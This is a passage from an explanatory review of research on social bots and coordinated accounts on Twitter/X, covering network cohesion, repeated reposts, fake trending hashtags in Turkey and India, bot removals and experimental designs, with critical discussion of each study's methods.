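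Li and colleagues measured cohesion in two ways, both using only accounts they had labelled human. The clustering coefficient is the share of a person's contacts who also have ties with each other:

C = 2e / [k(k − 1)]

Here k is the number of contacts and e is the number of ties between them. If a person has four contacts and three of the six possible pairs have ties, C is 0.5. If only one of those ties is left in September, C is 0.17. The other measure is human density, the share of possible ties between a community's human members that existed. The researchers calculated it for each of 642 communities with at least three humans. They found the communities by looking for overlapping groups of four users who all had ties with each other.

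An individual's exposure was the number of ties between that person's contacts and bots during the peak. The researchers left out the person's own ties to bots because people choose those themselves. A community's exposure was the share of possible ties between its humans and its bots that existed. The table shows how the change in cohesion from June to September varied with exposure (on a logarithmic scale), as the researchers added controls. The units differ between the two columns.

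| Controls | Change in individuals' clustering | Change in communities' human density |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.28 | −0.87 |
| Baseline clustering or density | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.89 |
| Also account characteristics | −0.04 | −0.71 |
| Also support for the movement | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.69 |

For individuals, controlling for how clustered people's contacts were to begin with removes nine tenths of the association. The remainder is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the others. For communities, the association stays significant with all the controls and at stricter bot thresholds, although it is then only about 60% as large. The model explains about 7% of the variation in how communities changed.

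Li and colleagues report that the losses were concentrated among supporters of the movement, and the regression for individuals supports this. Among people with above-median support, greater exposure was associated with a loss of clustering (a coefficient of about −0.06), while among everyone else it was associated with a gain (0.15). The "detractors" are everyone who scored at or below 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they include moderate supporters. For communities, the difference between supporters and others was in the same direction but was not significant at any threshold. It was also not significant for individuals when the researchers counted only reposts about Black Lives Matter in September, which left 714 people. The finding that losses were concentrated among supporters therefore depends on one of the two measures and on one way of defining a tie.

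The network as a whole did not become less cohesive. Average human clustering was 0.029 in June and 0.030 in September, and human density rose from 0.000056 to 0.000090. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the June network contains only tweets about the movement, while the September network contains everything the users reposted. Even so, they mean the finding concerns differences between more and less exposed groups, not a general loss of ties.

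Exposure was not random, and the results for communities fit particularly well with an alternative explanation, that a burst of reposting temporarily raised the density of both human-human and human-bot ties. Suppose that in June an extremely active community has ties between 80% of its human pairs and 60% of its human-bot pairs, while a quieter community has ties between 50% and 20%. By September, both have ties between only 20% of their human pairs. The active community has lost 60 percentage points of density and the quieter one 30, so bots seem to have destroyed ties even though the burst had simply ended. Controlling for human density in June could help test this explanation, but the researchers controlled only for density in May.

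The measure of individual exposure is a count, so it tends to rise with a person's number of ties. The paper lists this number as a control in its description of the method, but the regression tables don't include it.

Another problem is that some of the bot labels may be wrong. Depending on the threshold, the researchers labelled between 42% and 55% of the core as bots. If many of these accounts belong to people, such as popular activists and journalists, part of the measured exposure to bots is exposure to well-known humans, and the human network is missing some of its most important members. People who joined the protest by reposting famous accounts may well have had weaker ties to each other than long-standing activists did, and so would have drifted apart sooner even without bots.

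Li and colleagues accurately write in the abstract that greater exposure "predicts" steeper declines, but they use causal language elsewhere. In the discussion, they say that automated activity "actively disrupts the local social configurations" through which activists recognise allies, and propose that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding. They measured neither the noise nor how rewarding people found their conversations. Their design can show that ties declined more where there were more bots, but not that bots caused the decline.

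Even if the effect is real, it is a loss of cohesion, not displacement between hashtags. The person in the example and the four contacts could all have moved to a new hashtag, as the #YaMeCanse protesters may have done, and kept all their ties. That move would not have shown up in the study's measure of cohesion.

### Repeated reposts on X

Comparing posts avoids the need to decide who encountered a bot. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied a way of amplifying an existing post on X. An account reposts it, undoes the repost and reposts it again, so that it can reappear in followers' timelines. The title compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer with requests. If users' attention is limited, repeatedly pushing one post could leave less for other posts.

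The data cover 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026, in chains of at least 1,000 reactions that began with a post that X had classified as Japanese. Repeated reposts of the same post by the same account were rare, occurring in 0.2% of account-post pairs. Still, 895,086 posts were reposted three or more times by at least one account. Of the accounts that did this, 8,685 (2.4%) were responsible for 88% of such cases. The researchers did not try to determine which accounts were bots.

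To test whether repeated reposts bring in new people, Toya and colleagues matched posts that an account had reposted repeatedly in their first hours with posts that had no repeats. The matched posts started in the same month and at the same hour, and grew at a similar rate over those first hours. The outcome was the number of different accounts that reacted within seven days, so an account counted once however often it reposted. They also estimated each account's reach from the typical number of people who reacted after it reposted other posts once.

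With a three-hour window, about 34% fewer people reacted to posts with repeats than to their matches. When the main repeater had low reach, the post drew about 41% as many people as its match, but when the repeater had high reach, the two drew nearly the same number. In a regression, doubling the repeater's reach was associated with about 13% more people reacting, while doubling the number of repeats was associated with about 12% fewer.

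These figures don't mean that repeats drive people away, because accounts with small audiences may repeat posts that are failing to spread, as somebody promoting an unpopular petition might. When the researchers instead compared repeated posts with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once, the overall difference was close to zero. This comparison is more informative because it reduces the difference in reach between the groups. Toya and colleagues still describe the results as associations and the study as exploratory. Only 0.5% to 7.2% of posts with repeats had a suitable match, depending on the window.

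The result is relevant to hashtags because repeats raise activity counts without a matching rise in the number of people. But much of the repeating was not political. Where several habitual repeaters repeated the same post, 98% of the repeats went to posts written only in Chinese characters, and these posts appear to be mostly commercial spam. Political posts usually had a single repeater, who may have been a campaigner or just an enthusiastic supporter.

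Toya and colleagues conclude that repeating posts seems to show them again to an existing audience and add support to posts that were already growing, rather than take reach from other posts. This is reasonable, since a technique that brings in few new people has few obvious ways to draw them away from something else. But the researchers followed only the posts that accounts repeated and their matches, and had no record of what appeared in anyone's timeline. They did not examine reactions to other posts, which would have shown the loss if a repeated post had pushed another one out of view.

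## Natural experiments with artificially promoted trending hashtags

Comparisons of exposed and unexposed users can be biased because users' own interests affect what they see. Natural experiments can avoid this bias by using real events that change what users see, whatever their interests. One such event was Twitter adding a hashtag to its trending list, which showed the hashtag to millions of people at once, including those who followed nobody using it.

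If someone pays to push an obscure slogan onto the trending list on a day when nothing related to it has happened, no news event can explain the public's posts that follow, so researchers can credit those posts to the promotion. Ordinary trends don't allow this inference. People post in #SuperBowl because they are watching the game, because accounts they follow are posting about it, or because they saw it on the list, and an outsider can't separate these reasons.

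### Fake trends in Turkey

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, documented thousands of fake trends. To create each one, many accounts posted the same keyword at about the same time and soon deleted the posts, so the keyword appeared on the trending list with few posts behind it. The deleted posts were strings of random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", so they are unlikely to have persuaded anyone, and any effect on the public had to come almost entirely through the trending list.

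The researchers used an archive of 1% of all tweets that also recorded deletions. They found 19,485 different keywords that such campaigns had promoted between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that took part. They identified the accounts by their nonsense text and deletions, which is much more reliable than using a Botometer score.

They also reported that fake trends made up at least 20% of the top 10 global trends. That figure comes from a shorter period, 18 June to 1 September 2019, when the daily average was 19.7% in the global top 10 and 47.5% in Turkey's top five. The period included the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election on 23 June, so it may not be typical.

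Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Elmas and colleagues inspected 1,031 that were still active in March 2019, and 486 of them looked human, with original posts and conversations. They suspected that most of these were compromised accounts, which the operators could post from while the owners kept using them. They interviewed 13 owners and confirmed that someone else had partial control of their accounts. These accounts are partly automated, so they count as social bots under the broader definitions.

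The claim that no outside event caused the trends is mostly well supported. The researchers had exact trending times for about 1,650 fake trends. In 90.6% of these, deleted posts made up at least half of the posts before the keyword trended, so the researchers concluded that the campaigns had created these trends from scratch. "At least half" is a loose standard, because people already discussing the subject could have written the rest. But the typical fake trend reached the list only about five minutes after the posts that preceded it, compared with about an hour for other trends, which leaves little time for a discussion to develop.

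The public's response varied widely. Only the campaign accounts used a hashtag advertising a café in Samsun. Popular users adopted a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, a candidate in the Istanbul election, and got many reposts. #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") drew wide and mostly negative attention in September 2018. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) reports that at least five academic studies attributed that trend to the public because the posts that created it had disappeared.

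### How many posts the trending list adds

*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) used fake trends to estimate the effect of the trending list itself. Its Turkish data, from Elmas and colleagues, covered 418 hashtags from July 2019, with about 3 million tweets by 790,000 users.

Their Indian data covered 75 campaigns that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party, ran during the 2019 general election. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had collected the data for an earlier study, *Trend Alert* (2021). Organisers used WhatsApp groups to give volunteers pre-written tweets and a time to post them, and 62 of the 75 hashtags trended nationally on the day. The volunteers posted from their own accounts, so the Indian results concern coordinated humans, not bots. These trends are also harder to treat as independent of outside events, because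 most of the hashtags supported BJP events or initiatives that people may have posted about anyway.

The researchers divided the tweets into three groups:

- astroturfed tweets, which the campaign used to make the hashtag trend
- network-exposed tweets, whose authors followed someone who had already used the hashtag
- trending-exposed tweets, whose authors followed nobody who had used it, so the researchers assumed that they had found it on the trending list.

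They discarded the astroturfed tweets and fitted this model:

ln E[Y_th] = α + λD_th + τt + γ(D_th × t) + βN_th + ξ_h

E[Y_th] is the expected number of trending-exposed tweets with hashtag h in five-minute interval t, counted from when the hashtag trended. D_th is 1 if the hashtag is trending and 0 if not. N_th is the number of network-exposed tweets, and β is the change associated with each one. The constant α and the hashtag fixed effect ξ_h together give each hashtag its own baseline, so the model compares each hashtag with itself before and after it trended. τ is the rate of growth before the hashtag trended, and γ is the change in that rate afterwards. λ, the effect of interest, is the jump when the hashtag reaches the trending list.

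The model uses logarithms, so a λ of 0.836 means that the number of tweets is multiplied by e^0.836 = 2.31, an increase of about 130%. The table gives the four estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Data and version of the model | λ | Increase in tweets | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, with a separate term for the top 10 | 0.836 | 131% | 49% to 258% |
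| Turkey, without that term | 0.823 | 128% | 72% to 201% |
| India, earliest possible trending time | 0.506 | 66% | 16% to 137% |
| India, leaving out the uncertain hour | 0.524 | 69% | −8% to 211% |

These percentages look large because the starting numbers were small. Schlessinger and colleagues estimate the absolute effect at about one new tweet per minute, or five per interval. If that is a 131% increase, tweets rose from about 4 to about 9 per interval.

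The boost was also brief. In the Turkish model without the top-10 term, τ is 0.027 and γ is −0.027, so growth stopped once the hashtag was trending. Even if the extra tweet per minute had continued for an hour, it would have added only 60 tweets, while the median Turkish hashtag had 693 and the median Indian one 5,268. The campaigns that Elmas and colleagues detected used hundreds of posts each, so 60 tweets would be well under one human post per campaign post, compared with Gorodnichenko and colleagues' estimate of about two for "leave" bots during the Brexit campaign.

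Entering the top 10 added about 4% to the effect of being in the top 50, but this increase was not statistically significant. The estimate is imprecise because only 89 hashtags entered the top 10 and the top 50 at different times.

Schlessinger and colleagues thought the trending list mattered more for reaching new audiences. Trending-exposed users were less active than network-exposed users and had fewer followers, but in India about 40% of their followers encountered the hashtag through them, compared with 20% for network-exposed users. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since someone whose contacts have not used a hashtag probably has followers who have not seen it either. The researchers also counted people as exposed as soon as someone they followed used the hashtag, whether or not they read the tweet.

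They concluded that the list can't create a massively popular hashtag by itself, which fits their numbers. One of the researchers, Dean Eckles, was a paid consultant to Twitter while the paper was under revision.

### Who found the hashtag on the list?

Outsiders can't observe who looked at the trending list, so Schlessinger and colleagues had to infer it. The inference is sometimes wrong. Their model estimates a percentage increase in tweets classed as trending-exposed, which requires some of these tweets before the hashtag trended, when nobody could have found it on the list. The people who posted these earlier tweets may have seen the hashtag in a search, in their feed or on another site, or in a campaign tweet from someone they followed before the operators deleted it.

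These errors do not necessarily bias λ, which depends on the jump when the hashtag trended. People who find hashtags through search at a steady rate add to the baseline, not to the jump. The estimate is too high only if another source of tweets increased at the same moment.

The campaigns' own clients could be such a source. Elmas and colleagues found that operators sold trends as a service, and that the clients seemed to do the rest of the campaigning themselves. Of some 147,000 accounts with tweets that stayed up, only 817 also took part in the deleted pushes. Of the 6,566 keywords promoted in 2019, 19% were appeals to the government, such as food engineers' demands for jobs. If 200 food engineers had agreed to post as soon as their hashtag trended, discarding the operators' tweets would not remove the engineers' tweets. The model would then count the engineers who followed nobody already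 using the hashtag as people drawn in by the trending list.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Anyone who followed an account that had used the hashtag counts as network-exposed, even if they missed that tweet and later found the hashtag on the list. This matters most in India, where the BJP's main account had 17.4 million followers by January 2022. Only 2.5% of the users in the Indian data, about 6,100 people, were trending-exposed. Another 16% or so had tweeted the hashtag after exactly one account they followed had used it. If all of them had found it on the list, the total would be about 45,000, seven times as many. The true number is probably much closer to 6,100, but the data aren't enough to determine it.

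Timing causes further uncertainty. The researchers knew to within five minutes when the Turkish hashtags trended, but they describe the Indian records as half-hourly in one part of the paper and hourly in another. One version of their model assumes that each hashtag trended at the start of the uncertain hour, and the other, which they call the "donut hole", leaves that hour out. The coefficients are almost the same, but the donut-hole estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

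Neither version fully separates the effect of the trending list from the effect of the campaign itself. The volunteers began tweeting shortly before the hashtag trended, possibly within the same hour. Some may have written their own tweets instead of copying the prepared ones, and other people may have responded to the campaign without seeing the list. The donut-hole version compares the periods before and after this hour, so it could attribute the campaign's effect to the list. The 13 hashtags that did not trend could help separate the two effects, since volunteers promoted those as well, but their campaigns may have been weaker to begin with.

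Twitter's feed could also have shown a hashtag to people who followed nobody using it. Schlessinger and colleagues looked for signs that the feed treated trending hashtags differently, using another team's data on 148 trending hashtags. The hashtags' positions in the ranked and chronological feeds did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against the problem, because the hashtags came from other discussions and the test covers only whether trending hashtags ranked higher.

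### Do the new posts come from other hashtags?

The model counts only tweets in the promoted hashtag, so it can't estimate displacement from other hashtags. Suppose the trending list brings 60 people into a hashtag in an hour. The estimate is 60 whether all of them would otherwise have used another hashtag, or only 20 would have and the other 40 would have posted nothing. Researchers would need these people's other posts to tell the two cases apart, but Schlessinger and colleagues collected only tweets that contained the promoted hashtags.

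The trending list could also cause displacement without anyone changing hashtags. Its places are limited, so every fake trend takes one from another topic, which loses whatever boost the list was giving it. If that loss is as large as the gain that Schlessinger and colleagues estimated, it is about one tweet per minute at first. This is small for one trend, but at times nearly half the trends in Turkey's top five were fake, so the total loss to other topics could have been considerable. Researchers could look for this loss in hashtags that were falling down the list when a fake trend arrived.

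Counts of posts also miss people who notice a trend and write nothing. For *#TrendingNow*, Zhang and Ng (2023) ran an experiment with American university students in March 2022. They showed all participants the same seven topics from Twitter's trending lists, taken from either the United States or Singapore. Half the groups also saw each topic's rank and number of tweets, while the others saw the topics in random order without this information. Seeing the ranks changed which issues participants thought were important to other people and, through that, which issues they considered important themselves. This is evidence that the list can direct attention, but participants had read a ranking just before they were asked to make one, so some may have repeated it. The experiment did not measure what they later posted or read.

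### Removing the bots

If bots bring people into a hashtag, removing the bots should reduce human posts there. Twitter removed or disabled large groups of the Turkish accounts at least six times from June 2018 onward. In a follow-up study, Elmas identified about 212,000 of these accounts and traced what happened.

| Period | Average share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
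| 2020 | 21% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

More than 10,000 accounts stopped operating in October and November 2021, and the share of fake trends then fell from 30% to 10%. Within a year it had risen to 20%, because the operators had brought in other accounts. A removal therefore gives researchers only a limited time to observe a discussion with fewer bots.

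Elmas counted fake trends but didn't measure how people responded to losing them, so the study doesn't show whether human posts fell in the hashtags that the accounts had promoted. The timing of the removals also complicates such a test. Twitter may have acted when bots were unusually active, in which case some decline would have followed anyway. The June 2018 removal came in the same month as a Turkish general election, after which people would have posted less about politics with or without bots. During 2020 the share of fake trends fell without a large wave of suspensions, and Elmas suggested that Twitter might have been blocking the bots in advance or that demand had dropped during the pandemic lockdown.

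Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) compared bots and humans in a study of cancer misinformation, *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*. They examined Twitter's policies of removing accounts and content (from 2017), reducing their visibility (from 2018) and labelling misleading posts (from 2021). After most of these policies, the number of bots and their activity fell and stayed lower, but the researchers found no significant change among human users.

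If bots had been prompting many of the human posts, those posts should have fallen too. The policies also applied to people directly, which should have reduced human posts as well. The result is some evidence against a large effect of bots on humans. But a change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and growing public interest in the subject could have hidden a decline. Karami and colleagues were studying deterrence and did not test whether the loss of bots affected people's behaviour.

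Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 was a much broader change. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) found in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* that hate speech rose dramatically afterwards and most types of bot became more common, while astroturf bots became less common. The rise in hate speech can't be attributed to the additional bots, because the company's leadership and approach to moderation changed at the same time.

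Two studies of censorship have better comparison groups, although neither concerns bots. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) examines accounts that the platform withheld, or hid from users in particular countries. It compares 197 of these accounts with a control group of the same size. Engagement with the withheld accounts fell afterward, while engagement with the controls did not change. Some of the drop is automatic, since people can't like posts they can't see, and the comparison doesn't show what the lost audience did instead.

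*Censorship in Democracy* (2024) studies a ban on news outlets that applied in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy but not in the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It compares the daily share of users' tweets with a pro-Russian slant in the two groups of countries. The main conclusions held after the researchers excluded likely bots, though the estimate for the most slanted users changed. The same design could work for bots if a platform removed a bot network that had targeted only one country. Researchers could follow human posts in that country's hashtags and use a neighbouring country to estimate what would have happened without the removal.

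### When the list itself changes

Authorities have occasionally switched off a trending list. Sixth Tone's *Authorities Put 7-Day Freeze on Weibo's 'Hot Topics'* reported that in June 2020 China's internet regulator ordered Weibo, the country's largest microblogging site, to suspend its list for a week. Chen (2020), in *Trending in China*, reported the list's return under a headline asking whether users were better off without it. Weibo had also closed the list for about a week in January 2018.

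These closures could show how much the list concentrates discussion. If it draws people towards the same few hashtags, the entropy of hashtags in human posts should rise during a closure and fall when the list returns. The regulator imposed the closures to punish what it called disruption of online order, so the preceding weeks may have been unusual. The period after the 2018 closure is also a poor comparison, because the list returned with a new design (Chiu and Shen, *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*). Weibo also appears to fix some hashtags at certain ranks, which would make the comparison harder.

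The 2019 estimates may no longer apply to X. Twitter showed the same list to all users in a region, so Schlessinger and colleagues could treat a hashtag as trending for everyone in a country. Now that X tailors the list, a researcher would need to know which users saw the hashtag. Tailoring could also make the list more effective if X shows a fake trend mainly to people already interested in its subject.

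It is also harder now to infer that someone found a hashtag on the trending list. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* reported that X had fixed a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts that users did not follow. While the fault lasted, many people could have seen a hashtag in their feed that nobody they followed had used, and they would have counted as trending-exposed under Schlessinger and colleagues' rule. The feed is still changing. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict how long people will spend on a post. A researcher repeating the study today would need X's own records of what each user saw.

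## Field experiments with bots run by researchers

Researchers who run the bots themselves avoid most labelling errors and can assign exposure at random, but no random assignment is reported for the two Twitter experiments described below. The best randomised designs come from studies of news articles and advertisements, and researchers could adapt them to hashtags.

### Random assignment and interference between users

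In the earlier example of bots that influenced nobody, exposed users were still 12 points more likely to use hashtag B, because more of them were already interested in its subject. If the researcher had tossed a coin for each of the 2,000 users to decide who was exposed, about 500 of the 1,000 interested people would have ended up in each group. About 15% of both groups would then have used B, and the false effect would have disappeared. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody has measured, which matching can't do.

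Comparing targeted with untargeted users measures the bots' effect only if one user's assignment doesn't change another user's behaviour. On a social network it often does, which statisticians call interference. Suppose 2% of people would use hashtag B without bots, and bots raise this to 12% among the users they target. Untargeted users then see their friends posting in B, and the share of them using it rises to 6%. The difference between the groups is 6 percentage points, although use among targeted users rose by 10. If B also reaches a trending list that everyone sees, the difference could shrink further while use of B grows.

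Researchers usually limit spillover between treated and control users by dividing the network into clusters of people who interact mostly with each other, then assigning each cluster as a whole to treatment or control. This makes the estimate less precise, because members of a cluster tend to behave alike. With m users in each cluster and a correlation r between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. For 2,000 users in clusters of 20, with r = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 690 independent users.

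### Eight new hashtags in San Francisco

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, had students at the Technical University of Denmark build 39 Twitter bots that posed as people in the San Francisco Bay Area. By the time of the experiment, the bots had about 25,000 followers in total, and many users followed several bots. Some followers may have lived outside the area, because the bots had begun recruiting elsewhere.

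Between 15 November and 2 December 2014, the bots introduced eight hashtags that the researchers had not found on Twitter before. Most were cheerful or useful, such as #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #turkeyface, which invited people to edit a celebrity's face onto a turkey. One, #BanksySF, spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

The newness of the hashtags partly substitutes for a control group. Hardly anyone would have posted in #turkeyface without the bots, so human reposts can be attributed to the bots. This argument is weaker for #blackfridaystories, which other people could easily have invented on Black Friday.

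The size of the response is less clear. *Twitter Bots for Good* (Dawson, 2017), a University of Southern California press release, reports that several hashtags received more than 100 retweets and likes. But each bot was supposed to repost the first four tweets in every hashtag, which alone would produce about 150 reposts per hashtag. If the figure includes these, it is weak evidence of how much people responded.

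The researchers mainly studied how repeated exposure influences people. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of persuading someone, as with many infections. In complex contagion, exposures reinforce each other, for instance because people wait until several others have joined in.

Mønsted and colleagues knew which tweets the bots had sent but not which ones their followers had read, so they assumed that a follower sees each tweet with probability q. If each tweet seen leads to a repost with probability ρ, simple contagion predicts that after N tweets

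P(repost) = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

Their model of complex contagion instead counts κ, the number of different bots whose tweets the follower has seen:

P(repost | κ) = ρ_l + (ρ_h − ρ_l) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀)))

The probability rises from a low level ρ_l to a high level ρ_h around a threshold κ₀, and w sets how abruptly it rises.

Suppose followers see any given tweet with probability q = 0.2 and rarely repost a hashtag until they have seen it from three sources. One bot that tweets the hashtag ten times is still only one source, but ten bots that tweet it once each will reach the threshold for 32% of their shared followers. Under simple contagion, the two strategies would work equally well.

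The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The complex model did better for every value of q they tried. Its advantage was smallest when q was below 0.1, which may be the realistic range, since someone who follows hundreds of accounts could easily miss nine tweets in ten.

The comparison has two problems. The researchers sorted reposts by number of exposures for one model and by number of sources for the other, but the criterion is meant for comparing models of the same data. The simple model's errors also look like the result of diminishing returns from repeated tweets, not a missing threshold, because it predicted too few reposts after few exposures and too many after many. A model in which each additional bot had the same independent chance of prompting a repost might also have fitted well, but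 the paper doesn't report one.

A more basic difficulty is that people chose how many bots to follow. Suppose there is no reinforcement, but some keen people have a 10% chance of reposting for each bot they see, while everyone else has a 1% chance. Keen people also follow more bots, and make up, say, 5% of those who have seen one bot and 50% of those who have seen five. On average, 1.45% of people repost after seeing one bot and 23% after seeing five. Anyone who assumed all followers were alike would expect only 7% after five and wrongly conclude that the bots had reinforced each other.

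Theoretical work shows that this problem is general. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023) finds that ignoring differences in transmission rates biases estimates towards complex contagion. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) models groups in which each additional contagious member raises the risk by the same amount. That amount differs between groups, and the average across groups looks like a threshold because groups with many contagious members are mostly those where transmission is easy.

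In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of two communities whose members had a 1% or a 4% chance of infection per contact. A single curve fitted to everyone had the S shape that researchers associate with complex contagion, but only when the communities were well separated and susceptibility largely followed community lines. Tang and colleagues could distinguish this mixture of susceptibilities from real reinforcement by testing how well each explanation predicted people left out of the analysis. They cite Mønsted and colleagues' experiment but did not reanalyse its data, and they note that nobody has yet identified such a mixture in real contagion data.

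Mønsted and colleagues argue that using bots reduces the problem of homophily. Using bots does remove one form of the problem, since the bots were not the followers' real friends. Randomizing how many bots tweeted to each follower would have removed the rest.

The experiment is good evidence that people will repost new hashtags from automated accounts they follow, and weaker evidence that several sources work better than one. It provides almost no evidence on whether bots draw discussion away from other hashtags. The outcome was reposting, there was no rival hashtag, and someone who reposted a turkey joke did not necessarily post less about anything else. The followers had also chosen to follow the bots, unlike people who find a flooded hashtag through search.

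### Volunteers with bots before the 2015 British election

In *Bots and Political Influence* (2016), Murthy, Powell and colleagues joined existing political discussions instead of starting new ones. In March 2015 they asked 12 volunteers to open Twitter accounts and comment on three televised events: the last Prime Minister's Questions before the election, the party leaders' first interviews of the campaign, and an edition of the BBC's *Question Time*. They attached commercial software to half the accounts to automatically follow and repost other users. The volunteers didn't know whether their account would have a bot.

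The paper lists results for nine accounts. Five followed other users, as the software was meant to do, and had 26 followers in total. The four that followed nobody had four followers between them. Together the nine accounts posted 356 tweets in the three hashtags, and none received a repost or mention.

Murthy and colleagues had expected a significant effect and concluded that influence takes money, technical knowledge, time and an established network. None of the 356 tweets was reposted, which would be unlikely if the tweets were independent and the true repost rate were above about 1%. But the accounts were new, and the most popular had only 12 followers. They also contributed about 0.15% of the roughly 232,000 tweets in the three datasets, so even a successful bot would barely have changed the totals. The experiment shows that a few unknown accounts get ignored, as Linvill's #capacityauction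 accounts apparently were, but not what thousands of accounts would do.

The leaders' interviews (#BattleForNumber10) and *Question Time* (#BBCQT) aired on the same evening. Of the 23,980 accounts in the data that used #BBCQT, 8,248 (34%) also used #BattleForNumber10. With that much overlap, researchers could test for displacement by tracking the same people to see whether promoting one hashtag reduces their posts in the other. They would have to include misspellings such as #bcqt, which Murthy and colleagues found people using.

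### Randomising the week

Many outcomes of interest, such as the total number of posts in a hashtag, describe a whole country rather than any one user. For such outcomes, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, developed a design that treated the whole United States as the unit, so interference between Americans could not bias the comparison. As a result, an experiment affecting millions of people counted as only one observation.

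For each experiment, the researchers chose a policy area, such as immigration, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news. They would avoid a fortnight in which the president was due to give a speech on immigration, for example. Between two and five news outlets prepared articles on an agreed subject, and a coin toss decided which week they published them, so surprise events were as likely to fall in the week with the articles as in the week without them. The researchers had found that effects usually faded in less than a week, so effects from the first week were unlikely to carry over into the second.

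King and colleagues ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, in which outlets published about three more articles in a policy area in treated weeks than in control weeks. They reported that Americans wrote 13,166 additional posts about the policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or about 10% of the volume over six days. Only about 570 of the extra posts concerned the articles' specific subject.

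The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant, which tends to inflate estimates. King and colleagues give a rough confidence interval of about zero to twice the estimate. The articles also drew only about 26,700 additional page views, or two for each additional post. Either the posts prompted many more posts from people who hadn't read the articles, or the estimate is too high.

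To adapt this design to bots, researchers could choose two established hashtags on related subjects, A and B, and toss a coin to decide which of two weeks their accounts will promote B. Suppose that over many pairs of weeks, human posts in B average 1,000 in control weeks and 2,100 in treated weeks, while those in A average 9,000 and 8,400. B has gained 1,100 posts and A has lost 600. At most 600 of B's gain can be a net transfer from A, so at least 500 posts came from elsewhere. To find out whether those 600 posts moved to B, the researchers would also need to follow the accounts that normally use A.

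The main obstacle is the number of weeks the experiment needs. If posts in A typically differ by 20% between two similar weeks, detecting a 5% loss with the usual 80% probability would take about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.05² = 125 pairs of weeks, or nearly five years. Running experiments in several countries or unrelated discussions at once would shorten the time. Detecting a 20% loss would take only about eight pairs.

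### Randomising clusters of users

A newer experiment used clusters of users and tried to measure interference as well as avoid it. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had posted, reposted or liked hate speech against ethnic groups at least twice. Between November 2023 and April 2024, X could show users in the treatment group a 42-second video advertisement in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate. The experiment used openly promoted posts, not bots.

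The researchers divided the users into 4,253 clusters according to who had mentioned whom, and assigned each cluster to treatment or control with equal probability. They then reversed each individual's assignment with a probability of 18%. In a treated cluster of 50 people, about nine would be ineligible for the advertisement and the rest would be eligible. Comparing the ineligible users with untreated users in control clusters gives an estimate of the indirect effect.

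X delivered the advertisement to 45.8% of the treatment group. The whole group made 2.5% fewer hate posts than the control group, which implies a reduction of 2.5 / 0.458 = 5.5% among users who received the advertisement. But total posting also fell by 4.6%, so the advertisement may have led people to post less of everything. Researchers who counted only posts in hashtag A could mistake a general decline like this for displacement. Jahani and colleagues also found that the accounts treated users reposted had 3.4% more followers on average than those control users reposted, which is weak evidence that users' attention shifted as well as declined.

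The researchers found no indirect effect among the participants. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment, and about 78% of the reposted accounts changed from month to month. Clusters based on past mentions therefore did not predict well whose posts people would later repost. The same would probably be true of bot experiments on X.

Jahani and colleagues also looked for effects further along the network. They selected 400 "upstream" accounts outside the experiment that had received at least 37% of their reposts from participants. Random assignment gave some of these accounts more treated reposters than others. Each additional percentage point in the treated share of an account's audience was associated with 2.9% fewer hate reposts by participants and 2.1% fewer by non-participants, though the second figure was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.075).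 The researchers calculated that this implied an average reduction of about 53%.

That number is hard to reconcile with the direct effect. Treated users made only 2.6% fewer hate reposts, so adding one percentage point to the treated share should directly remove about 0.03% of an account's hate reposts, roughly a hundredth of the estimate. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranking system magnified the change by showing posts from smaller accounts to fewer people once engagement fell. This is possible, but they did not observe the rankings. The direct effect could also have been unusually strong for these 400 accounts, or the estimate could be partly inflated by chance.

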